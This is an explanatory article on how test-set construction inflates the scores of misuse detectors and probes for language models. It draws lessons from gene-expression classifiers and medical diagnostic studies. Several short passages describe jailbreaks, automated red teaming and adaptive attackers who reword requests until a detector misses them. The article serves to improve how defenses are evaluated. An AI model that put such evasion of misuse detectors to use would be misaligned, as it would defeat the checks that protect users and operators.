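# Class-separated test sets and how well misuse classifiers handle new attacks

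## How misuse classifiers are scored, and what it means to select for separation

A misuse classifier, or detector, is a program that estimates how likely an input is to be malicious. The input may be a file, a network connection or a request to a chatbot. Developers test the detector on examples that people have labelled malicious or benign, and publish the result as a score. Operators use that score to help decide whether to deploy the detector.

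In a class-separated test set, malicious and benign examples differ more from each other than they do in the traffic the detector will handle. Researchers often create this separation unintentionally, by dropping examples with doubtful labels or by taking the attacks from one public collection and the harmless text from another. The detector then does well, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone how much of the result comes from the detector and how much from the test set.

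### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers give each input a number, and whoever runs the classifier chooses a threshold above which it flags the input. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of malicious examples flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign examples flagged. The names for these rates differ between fields. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) lists recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate as other names for the detection rate, and false-positive rate and fall-out for the false-alarm rate.

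Suppose a detector scores five benign requests at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five malicious ones at 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.50, it flags four malicious requests and one benign one, so the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the detection rate falls to 60%. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector catches every malicious request, but the false-alarm rate rises to 40%.

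The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a random malicious example scores higher than a random benign one. For example, five malicious and five benign requests make 25 pairs. The malicious request at 0.30 outscores three benign ones, the request at 0.55 outscores four, and the other three outscore all five. The malicious request therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, for an AUC of 0.88. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every malicious example above every benign one gets 1.

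### Class separation and its link to AUC

Psychologists who study memory and perception have long used a measure of how far apart two groups of scores lie. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, define d′ ("d-prime") as the distance between the means of the two distributions in units of their shared standard deviation. For a misuse classifier:

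d′ = (mean malicious score − mean benign score) / common standard deviation

If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with equal spread, d′ fixes the AUC completely:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*. A randomly chosen malicious score minus a randomly chosen benign score again follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the gap between the class means, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of either class because the two variances add up. The malicious example scores higher when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2).

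In the ten-request example, the means are 0.26 and 0.67 and the common standard deviation is about 0.24, which gives a d′ of 1.7 and a predicted AUC of 0.89. Counting pairs gives 0.88, but with so few scores the close agreement is partly luck.

Under the same model, the detection rate at any false-alarm rate p is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d′), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives this formula. The table shows results from both formulas.

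| d′ | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Near the top of its scale, the AUC changes little even when detectors perform very differently at the thresholds operators can tolerate. When d′ rises from 3 to 4, the AUC rises only from 0.98 to 0.998, while the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 75% to 95%.

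Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high where attacks are rare. If one request in a thousand is malicious, then 100,000 requests contain 100 malicious ones. At that false-alarm rate, a detector with a d′ of 3 flags 75 of them along with 999 benign requests, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against reading an ROC curve on its own because it does not reflect how common attacks are, which affects how useful an alarm is.

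Real scores seldom follow two normal distributions of equal spread. Malicious traffic mixes many methods, so its scores may well vary more than benign ones. When the distributions are normal but differ in spread, d_a can replace d′. It divides the gap between the means by the root-mean-square average of the two standard deviations. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the formula relating d_a to the AUC, which has the same form as the one for d′. The table shows roughly how separation and error rates move together, but it is not precise enough to convert one published figure into another to two decimal places.

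### Probes

Many detectors for language models are probes. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as a way to analyse models by training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's internal representations. Alain and Bengio introduced the simplest version, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For misuse detection, developers train the probe to predict the label "malicious" instead of a linguistic property.

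*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a detector at Google DeepMind scores requests. A linear probe multiplies the activations at each token by a fixed list of weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over all tokens in the request. A standard function converts this average into a score between 0 and 1, and the system acts if the score exceeds the threshold. Since the language model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds only its own computation. Having a second language model read every request could double the total computation.

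Training sets the weights to whatever values best reproduce the labels. If the malicious training examples are longer than the benign ones, or come from a website with its own formatting, then weights that respond to length or formatting may do as well as weights that respond to intent. A feature that predicts the label in the training datasets for a reason unrelated to misuse is called a shortcut. Shortcuts occur in all kinds of classifier. Arp and colleagues describe a network-intrusion dataset in which many attacks come from one region of the network, so a model may learn to recognise a range of addresses without learning anything about attacks in general.

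### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the weights on the training data and use the validation data to compare versions of the detector and choose the threshold. They should leave the test data alone until the end, because the score on it is meant to estimate how well the detector performs on new inputs.

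The separation is easy to break by accident. Arp and colleagues mention researchers who compute word weights over the entire collection before splitting it, which lets information about the test examples into the training. A developer can also break it by trying many thresholds on the test data and reporting the best result. Arp and colleagues advise splitting off the test data early and storing it separately until the final evaluation. As a further precaution, Kramár and colleagues draw the validation and test data from different distributions, so that they do not tune the threshold on the same kind of material as the test data.

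### Three ways to select for separation

Researchers can select features, which are measured properties of an input, such as the frequency of a word, the activity of a gene or one number in a list of activations. With thousands of candidates and few examples, some features will separate the two classes by luck. Choosing features on the training data alone doesn't bias the test, because the lucky ones fail there. If researchers also use the test examples to choose, the luck that gets a feature selected also raises the test score. This is called feature selection bias, and it is best known from gene-expression studies.

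They can also select test examples. In the ten-request example, suppose someone removes the benign request at 0.60 and the malicious one at 0.30 as "unclear". Every remaining malicious request now outscores every benign one, so the AUC rises from 0.88 to 1 even though the detector hasn't changed. The gap between the means grows from 0.41 to 0.59 and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.155, so d′ rises from 1.7 to 3.8. Medical researchers call this inflation spectrum bias, which arises when they try out a test on the plainly ill and the plainly healthy. In security, the removal often looks like sensible data cleaning, because labellers tend to disagree on the awkward examples. Arp and colleagues say that researchers must not remove examples with uncertain labels from the test data.

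Researchers can also select in the other direction by adding hard negatives, which are benign examples that closely resemble malicious ones. Kramár and colleagues include them because requests for help defending a computer system read much like requests for help attacking one. A test set with many hard negatives can give a lower score than ordinary traffic would. Whether a score is inflated or deflated therefore depends on the population it is meant to represent, and papers do not always name one.

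Finally, researchers can select whole datasets, taking every malicious example from one source and every benign example from another. Tsue and colleagues, whose own subject is breast X-rays from two countries, worked out what mixing sources does to the AUC. Imagine two datasets, A and B. Within each, the detector separates malicious from benign by a distance a, in standard deviations. It also gives everything in B a score that is higher by m, because of style, length or some other mark of origin. If all benign examples come from A and all malicious ones from B, their formula reduces to

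AUC = Φ((a + m)/√2)

The mark of origin, m, adds directly to the real ability, a. With a = 1 and m = 2, the AUC is 0.98, though it would be 0.76 within either dataset. With a = 0 and m = 3, a detector that cannot tell malicious from benign also reaches 0.98. A partial imbalance has a smaller effect. If B supplies four-fifths of the malicious examples and one-fifth of the benign ones, the first detector gets about 0.88.

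When both datasets contain both classes, evaluators can check for inflation in the pooled AUC by comparing it with the AUC within each dataset. This check is impossible when one dataset is purely malicious, which is when the inflation is largest, because computing that dataset's AUC would require benign examples.

### Degrees of novelty

Developers often report that a detector works on "unseen" attacks. The word covers very different tests.

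The mildest kind of novelty is a new example of a known attack. The developer shuffles one collection of prompts, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. Statisticians call such test data in-distribution because they come from the same sources as the training data. No test prompt appears in the training data, but similar prompts do, and both sets reflect the habits of whoever compiled the collection.

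Testing a classifier on a dataset it was not trained on is harder. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the developer trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a paper on probes for malicious inputs, reports results only on benchmarks that were not used to train the probe. Such test data are out-of-distribution, but to varying degrees. Datasets can share attack methods, and the benchmarks in that paper are all chat-style, so the paper does not vary the genre of the input.

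An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same method, such as hiding a request inside a fictional story. Leave-one-family-out evaluation removes every example of one family from training and tests the classifier on that family. This comes closer to what operators fear, which is a new method invented after the classifier is deployed. The result depends on how the researcher divides attacks into families, since two families with different names may use much the same method.

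An attacker who adapts to the detector submits a request, sees whether it gets through, rewords it and tries again. A fixed test set cannot represent these attacks because the attacker creates them in response to the detector. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), researchers have spent a decade working out how to construct meaningful evaluations against adaptive adversaries.

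One evaluation can span several of these degrees. Kramár and colleagues use short attack prompts in training, validation and test. Only their test data includes existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and the results of automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that the detector misses. A single average over these attacks would hide which ones the detector can handle.

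### Two questions about one score

Whether a reported score is too high is really two questions, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether the score is accurate for the population it is claimed to describe. If a classifier has a reported AUC of 0.98 on last year's requests to a chatbot, it should score about the same on a fresh random sample of those requests, with the awkward cases left in. If it scores lower, the selection of features, examples or datasets has inflated the reported score. The remedy is to sample better and keep the test data separate.

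The other question is whether the score predicts performance on attacks that did not exist, or that nobody had collected, when the developers trained the detector. Even a perfect sample of known attacks does not settle this. Suppose the AUC of 0.98 is accurate for known attacks, with a d′ of 3, and a new family appears whose mean score is only one standard deviation above the benign mean. For that family the AUC is 0.76, and at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate the detector catches 9% of attacks, compared with 75% of known ones.

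A classifier's threshold may not suit a new dataset, even if the classifier still ranks malicious inputs above benign ones as well as before. If all scores on the new dataset, malicious and benign alike, are one standard deviation higher, the AUC stays at 0.98 but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. This problem won't show up in a study that reports only the AUC, or in one that sets a new threshold for each test dataset using its labels.

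The two errors can also occur together. A researcher may carefully hold out an attack family but still take all the benign examples from a different source than the attacks. The held-out attacks then use a new method but share familiar surface features with the old ones, so the detector's score on the new family is inflated in the same way as its score on the old families.

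## Gene-expression classifiers whose features were chosen on the test data

In the mid-1990s biologists began to use microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single tissue sample. Researchers then tried to use these measurements to tell tumours from healthy tissue, or one cancer from another. They typically had fewer than 100 samples and several thousand genes, so many of them first selected the few genes that best separated the classes. Around 2001 several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost without error. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined those reports in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* and found that the groups had chosen the genes using the same samples on which they later measured the error.

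### Two datasets with near-perfect results

Ambroise and McLachlan used two public datasets. The colon dataset has 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The leukaemia dataset has 72 samples, 47 from one type of the disease and 25 from another, with measurements of 7,129 genes.

Xiong and colleagues, one of the earlier groups, had run forward selection on all the samples. This method starts with no genes and repeatedly adds the one that helps the classifier most. They then split the samples at random into a training and a test set, fitted the classifier to the training set, counted its errors on the test set, and averaged over 200 such splits. With three genes and 5% of the samples in the test set, the error was 10.7% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. Although the classifier was never fitted to the test samples, they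 had already helped to pick the three genes.

### Selection before and inside cross-validation

Researchers with few samples usually can't spare any for a separate test set, so they use cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the samples into ten parts (folds), train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each fold once. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, in which each fold is a single sample.

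The faulty procedure runs like this:

1. Rank all genes by how well they separate the classes, using every sample and its label.
2. Keep the best few and discard the rest.
3. Divide the samples into ten parts.
4. Train on nine parts with the kept genes, count the errors on the tenth, and repeat for each part.

There is nothing wrong with steps 3 and 4 by themselves. The damage is done in step 1, because a gene that separates the classes by luck across all 62 samples will usually also separate them in any six that someone sets aside afterwards. Ambroise and McLachlan call this internal cross-validation. The external cross-validation that they recommend does the same things in a different order:

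1. Divide the samples into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Rank all genes on the other nine parts only.
3. Keep the best few and train on the same nine parts.
4. Count the errors on the part set aside.
5. Repeat for each part, going back to the full list of genes every time.

The genes selected may differ greatly from one round to the next. This is not a problem, because the average error measures the whole procedure, including gene selection. The developer then runs the procedure once more on all the samples to produce the classifier that will be used.

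With forward selection and three genes, internal leave-one-out cross-validation gave an error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data, consistent with the published figures. External ten-fold cross-validation gave errors of about 15% and 5%, respectively.

Ambroise and McLachlan also tested a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted gene measurements and places the boundary as far as possible from both classes. They selected genes by recursive feature elimination, which trains on all genes, drops those with the smallest weights, then retrains and repeats. They ran fifty trials, each time keeping half of the colon samples out of both selection and training. The lowest error on the untouched half, across all numbers of genes, was 17.5%. When they used all the samples, they put the bias of the internal estimate at 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data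 and 2 to 3 for leukaemia, whose two classes are easier to separate.

They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that the genes could no longer predict them, and repeated the analysis each time. Internal cross-validation still gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would give.

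The colon data also included six samples whose labels other researchers had doubted. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the estimated selection bias almost vanished. They did not take this as evidence that the faulty procedure was sound, because a dataset without its difficult samples will give an error near zero whichever genes one picks.

### Ten features of pure noise

We can work out the size of the effect by hand. Suppose a developer has 50 malicious and 50 benign requests and measures 10,000 features on each, all random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No feature is related to the label, so any classifier built on these features will be right half the time on new requests.

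For a single feature, the average over 50 requests has a variance of 1/50. The difference between the two class averages has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. The developer keeps the ten features with the largest differences in either direction, which is one in every thousand features. The most extreme thousandth of a normal distribution lies more than 3.29 standard deviations from the mean, and 3.56 on average. The kept features therefore differ between the classes by about 3.56 × 0.2 = 0.71 on average.

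Ten independent features, added up with the right signs, have a gap ten times as large and a standard deviation √10 times as large. The apparent separation is

d′ = 0.71 × √10 ≈ 2.25

With the threshold halfway between the class means, the share classified correctly is Φ(d′/2) = Φ(1.12), or 87%.

Five-fold cross-validation after the selection takes off only a little. In each round the classifier learns from 80 requests and is tested on 20. The selection has already fixed the difference D in the full sample. If the 80 training requests show a difference of D + e, the remaining 20 must show D − 4e, because there are a quarter as many of them. The standard deviation of e is 0.1. A classifier that weights each feature by its training difference thus leans slightly towards features that do worse on the held-out requests. The average of D² is about 0.51, so the separation falls to

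d′ = √10 × (0.51 − 4 × 0.01) / √(0.51 + 0.01) ≈ 2.06

and the accuracy to Φ(1.03), or 85%. The true figure is 50%.

If the developer repeats the selection in every round using only the 80 training requests, the ten selected features look even better in those requests, with an average difference of about 0.8, because chance differences are larger in a smaller sample. In the 20 held-out requests, their expected difference is zero, and the accuracy averages 50%. With 100 requests in all, the accuracy of a single run will usually be within about ten points of 50%.

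The same calculation for other sizes, always with ten features kept, gives:

| Noise features | Requests per class | Average difference of the kept features | Accuracy, selection before five-fold cross-validation | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.71 | 85% | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.41 | 69% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.22 | 63% | 50% |

Using ten times as much data reduces the bias considerably but does not remove it. Detectors for language models can have the same bias, for instance when developers rank thousands of sparse-autoencoder features (patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations) by how much they differ between classes.

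*A Case Study*, a section of an online textbook, describes a real case of nearly the same size. A researcher had 75 samples per class and about 10,000 predictors, and hoped for 80% accuracy. With methods that select features as part of the fitting, the best cross-validated accuracy was just under 60%. By the calculation above, using all 150 samples to pick the ten best of 10,000 noise features before five-fold cross-validation would have given roughly the 80% accuracy the researcher hoped for.

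### The .632+ bootstrap

Ambroise and McLachlan prefer ten-fold to leave-one-out cross-validation because leave-one-out estimates, though nearly unbiased, vary widely between small datasets. As an alternative, they suggest the .632+ bootstrap, which Efron and Tibshirani introduced in *The .632+ Bootstrap Method* (1997).

A bootstrap sample is a random draw of n cases, with replacement, from the n available. It contains on average about 63.2% of the distinct cases. The developer selects features and trains on the bootstrap sample, tests on the cases it missed, and repeats the whole procedure, selection included, for many samples (Ambroise and McLachlan used 30). The average error on missed cases, B1, is somewhat too high, because each classifier has seen fewer distinct cases than the final one will. The error on the training data itself, AE, is too low. The estimate combines them:

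B.632+ = (1 − w) × AE + w × B1, where w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368r) and r = (B1 − AE) / (γ − AE)

Here γ is the expected error rate if the features and labels were unrelated, and r measures how far the classifier has overfitted, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a classifier with no training errors and a B1 of 20% on the colon data, where γ is about 46%, r is 0.44, w is 0.75 and the estimate is 15%. If the labels were shuffled, B1 would be near 46%, so r and w would be about 1 and the estimate about 46%. An older version with w fixed at 0.632 would give 29% on the shuffled labels, wrongly suggesting that the features help predict them.

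On the colon data, the .632+ estimate was more biased than external ten-fold cross-validation, but its typical total error was slightly smaller on both datasets. *Prediction error estimation* (Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer, 2005) later compared several methods for small studies that select from thousands of features. Leave-one-out cross-validation, ten-fold cross-validation and the .632+ bootstrap had the smallest bias for one common type of classifier, while a single split into training and test data was seriously biased. Selecting features inside the validation procedure matters much more than which of the three methods a developer uses.

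### Brain scans

The mistake continued after the microarray debate. Wen, Samper-González and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible evaluation of diffusion MRI features for automatic classification of patients*, measured its effect on scans of 46 people with Alzheimer's disease and 46 healthy people. The features were the values of two measures of how water moves through the tissue, taken at each voxel, one of the small cubes that make up a scan. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people classified correctly.

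Selecting voxels on all 92 people before cross-validation raised balanced accuracy by 5% to 40% in relative terms. In the worst case, recursive feature elimination reached 1.00 on one of the two measures, against at best 0.75 with selection inside the folds. On the other measure, it reached 0.82 against 0.77. Ranking each voxel separately gave 0.77 against 0.71 on one measure and 0.82 against 0.76 on the other.

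Wen and colleagues also reviewed 34 earlier papers on the same task. Eight selected features outside the folds, and seven did not make clear where they selected them. All five papers that reported an accuracy of 99% or more are among these 15.

### Choosing the best result afterwards

External cross-validation removes the bias from choosing genes, but the developer still has to decide how many genes to keep. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, measure the error at each stage. Their data cover 5,422 genes in 78 breast-cancer patients, of whom 44 stayed free of metastases for more than five years and 34 did not. With eight genes, internal cross-validation gives an error of 15% and external cross-validation 29%.

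But they tried fourteen different numbers of genes, and 29% was the lowest external error of the fourteen (256 genes did equally well). Choosing eight genes because they gave the lowest error again uses the test results to make the choice. Nested cross-validation avoids this. Within each set of nine training parts, the developer runs another cross-validation to choose the number of genes, then selects that many, trains the classifier, and tests it on the tenth part. The estimated error rises to 37%, the same as with all 5,422 genes and no selection. Predicting a good outcome for everyone would be wrong for 44% of the patients.

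Choosing the classifier with the lowest error has the same effect. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, shuffled the labels of the colon data and a prostate-cancer dataset 20 times and ran 124 classifier variants on each shuffle. The variants came from ten standard methods with different settings and different ways of choosing genes. The lowest five-fold cross-validated error in each shuffle had a median of 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data, while the median error over all variants was 43% and 52%.

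A fair baseline for the colon data is 35% rather than 43%, because a classifier that calls every sample a tumour is wrong only 35% of the time. Against that baseline, the bias is about 4 percentage points instead of 12. On the prostate data, where the classes are almost equal in size, the bias is about 8 points against a classifier that always predicts the larger class. Most of the bias came from choosing among methods, and tuning the settings added only moderately to it. Boulesteix and Strobl concede that few analysts will try 124 variants, but analysts also make choices that the experiment left out, such as how to filter the raw data.

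They advise leaving a validation set unused until the final classifier is fixed, which they think is practical with about 150 samples or more. With fewer, they suggest reporting the lowest error alongside the lowest error on shuffled labels. For the colon data, that would be 11% with the real labels and 31% with shuffled ones, so the genes carry information. The comparison also accounts for the number of variants tried, which readers seldom know.

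Even researchers who know about the problem still run into it. Wen and colleagues correctly selected features inside the folds, but their best balanced accuracy for Alzheimer's disease, 0.94, is the highest across eleven settings for the share of voxels kept. The inflation is probably small, since neighbouring settings give related results, but nested selection of the setting would have removed the doubt.

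The choice of datasets offers a similar opportunity. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 papers on feature-selection methods. In the papers that allowed a comparison, the new method beat every rival on 78% of datasets on average, and the rate tended to be lower in papers that tested on more datasets. This pattern can't prove selective reporting, because it is also harder for a new method to outperform its rivals in a mature field. But the paper does show that, for one method, leaving out the three hardest of eight datasets would raise average accuracy from 83.95% to 92.61%.

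### Selecting on the training data alone

Choosing features by how well they separate the classes is acceptable as long as the developer uses only the training data, because features that separate the classes only by chance then fail on the held-out cases. Selection can be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In Ambroise and McLachlan's support vector machines, the corrected error stayed about the same until only about 64 genes were left, and a test that measures 64 genes is cheaper than one that measures 7,129.

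Li, Zhang and Neal (2007), in *A Method for Avoiding Bias from Feature Selection*, point out that a classifier fitted to selected features can give overconfident probabilities, because it treats those features as if they will separate new cases as well as they separated the training cases. It may give a 90% probability to cases of which only 70% turn out positive. They correct this by having the model take account of the discarded features, or at least of the fact that each correlated too weakly with the label to be kept. A developer who sets a detector's threshold from its stated probabilities needs a similar correction or fresh data.

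Ranking features without looking at the labels is a borderline case. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* requires researchers to set samples aside before any selection, except when the screening ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 features that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is safe. Screening inside the folds avoids the dispute and only adds computing time.

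Researchers may also use a shortlist of features that someone else chose. The breast-cancer data had become known for a signature of 70 genes, picked for their correlation with outcome in the same 78 patients. McLachlan and colleagues got an error of 23% when they cross-validated a classifier on those 70 genes, and 32% when they picked a new top 70 in every round. They could make this correction only because they also had measurements of the genes outside the shortlist.

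### New patients and new attacks

In external cross-validation, the test samples play no part in selecting the genes, but they still come from the same collection as the training samples. The 78 breast-cancer patients were all under 55, had no cancer in their lymph nodes and had received no adjuvant therapy (additional treatment meant to keep the cancer from returning). The 37% error is an estimate for similar patients, and Boulesteix and Strobl insist on testing such a classifier on fresh data from outside the collection before anyone uses it in a clinic.

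Correct cross-validation also fails to detect shortcuts. If a laboratory processed all its tumour samples in one week and all its normal samples in another, genes that react to the processing would separate the classes in every fold. These genes would be selected each time and, unlike noise features, would still predict the class of held-out samples. They would stop working only when the classifier was used at another laboratory.

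A larger dataset does not help if its labels depend on the old features. Later researchers extended the breast-cancer study to 295 patients, but they sorted the patients into good and poor prognosis by a rule built on the gene signature instead of by actual outcomes. McLachlan and colleagues found error rates as low as 14% with those labels, but no lower than 26% with the actual outcomes, which were known for 240 of the patients. The same problem can arise when developers use an existing misuse detector to label new test data.

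Cross-validation also cannot measure how well a detector would catch an attack family that is missing from the collection, because that family is missing from every fold.

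## Medical tests evaluated on severe cases and healthy controls

Unlike the gene-expression researchers, who chose features for a fixed set of samples, researchers who evaluate a medical test usually already have the feature, such as the level of a protein in the blood, and choose the people. They need some people who certainly have the disease and some who certainly don't, and the easiest places to find them are a hospital ward and a list of healthy volunteers. The patients on the ward mostly have advanced disease, and the volunteers seldom have the other illnesses that cause similar symptoms. A family doctor who later uses the test sees patients with early disease, vague symptoms or a different illness, so the test is wrong more often.

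Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test can look better than it is at ruling a disease in or out unless the study covers a broad range of people both with and without the disease. Their examples were two tests that had disappointed doctors after early promise. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release into the blood, and the other used the dye nitro-blue tetrazolium to look for bacterial infection.

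The inflation became known as spectrum bias, after the spectrum of patients in a study. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because a test really does perform differently in different groups. In one example they cite, a positive exercise test for coronary artery disease multiplied the odds of disease by 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and by 17 in patients with lower blood pressure. Both figures are correct, and the bias arises when someone reports the figure for one group as if it applied to another.

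### Why clear-cut cases raise the score

Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is the detection rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why both depend on which people are tested. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. A slightly inaccurate measurement will often misclassify someone whose true value is 6.9 or 7.1, but hardly ever someone at 5 or 12. The error rate therefore depends on how many people in the study are close to the cut-off.

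They simulated this for two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When the true values formed a single bell curve, the sensitivity was 85% and the specificity was 95%. When the values formed two humps with few people in between, the same kind of measurement had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Researchers can create the second pattern by recruiting patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

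Other conditions can also cause false alarms. Kidney failure, for example, can raise levels of B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure. A control group of healthy volunteers contains few patients with such conditions, so the test's specificity looks higher than it will be in a clinic.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the consequences. A family doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection in patients with colds and sore throats. One compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other covers the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the first report implies that 78% of positive results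 are correct, while the second implies 50%.

### The diagnostic odds ratio

To compare the effect of study design across many different tests, researchers combine sensitivity and specificity into a single number, the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). It is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

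A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a DOR of 4 × 4 = 16. A useless test has a DOR of 1.

The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) measures the effect of a design feature by dividing the DOR in studies that have the feature by the DOR in studies of the same test that lack it. An RDOR of 3.0 would raise the DOR in the example from 16 to 48. If sensitivity and specificity share the increase equally, each has odds of √48, or 6.9 to 1, and appears to be about 87%. Under the normal model with equal spread, the AUC would then appear to be 0.95 instead of 0.88. If only specificity is inflated, it rises from 80% to 92%.

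The DOR can stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions. A test with 90% sensitivity and 64% specificity also has a DOR of 16, although it raises nearly twice as many false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a bias with opposite effects on sensitivity and specificity can leave the RDOR close to 1.

### How large the effect is

Lijmer and colleagues published an estimate in 1999 from 184 studies, which contained 218 evaluations of tests. Studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group had an RDOR of 3.0 relative to studies of ordinary clinical patients. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 31 other meta-analyses, covering 487 studies. They separated studies of severe cases and healthy controls from case-control studies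 that avoided such extremes. (A case-control study recruits people with and without the disease separately.)

The table gives their results with 95% confidence intervals. For each ratio, the last column gives the sensitivity and specificity that a test would appear to have if both were really 80%.

| Design feature | RDOR (95% interval) | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate diseased and control groups (Lijmer and colleagues) | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% (85–89%) |
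| Severe cases and healthy controls (Rutjes and colleagues) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% (76–96%) |
| Other case-control designs (Rutjes and colleagues) | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Nonconsecutive patients (Rutjes and colleagues) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% (80–85%) |

The ratio of 4.9 is the largest in the table, but its interval runs from a moderate underestimate of accuracy to a very large overestimate. Because the interval includes 1, the result alone cannot establish that using severe cases and healthy controls inflates measured accuracy. It isn't evidence against inflation either, because a ratio of 3.0 is well inside the interval. The two point estimates also don't show that the bias is worse than Lijmer and colleagues thought.

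Only five of the 487 studies used severe cases and healthy controls, and they came from two meta-analyses. The overestimation was severe in the one on a blood test for a type of bacterial infection, and much smaller in the one on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Because the two effects differ so much, their average is a poor guide to the size of the effect for a third test.

Lijmer and colleagues got a narrower interval partly because they assumed that a design flaw has the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary between meta-analyses, so most of their intervals were wider even though they had 269 more studies. The range from 2.0 to 4.5 is therefore probably too narrow to predict the effect on any particular test. Both analyses also compare different studies with each other, and studies with healthy controls may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded.

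Newer comparisons for single diseases vary just as much. For tests that detect an early antibody to the chikungunya virus, *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* found a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% and specificity of 99.3% in case-control studies, compared with 83.2% and 96.1% in the other studies. These figures give an RDOR of about 16, although a small change in specificity has a large effect on the odds when specificity is near 100%. For tests that detect a later antibody, only the specificity differed clearly.

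The difference can also go the other way. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of programs that detect dying bone in hip images. The DOR was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. Healthy people are unlikely to be harder to tell apart from patients than people with other diseases are, so the four studies may have had better programs or clearer images. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease made no material difference. But the five remaining studies only narrowed the DOR to between 69 and 1,130, so a threefold bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

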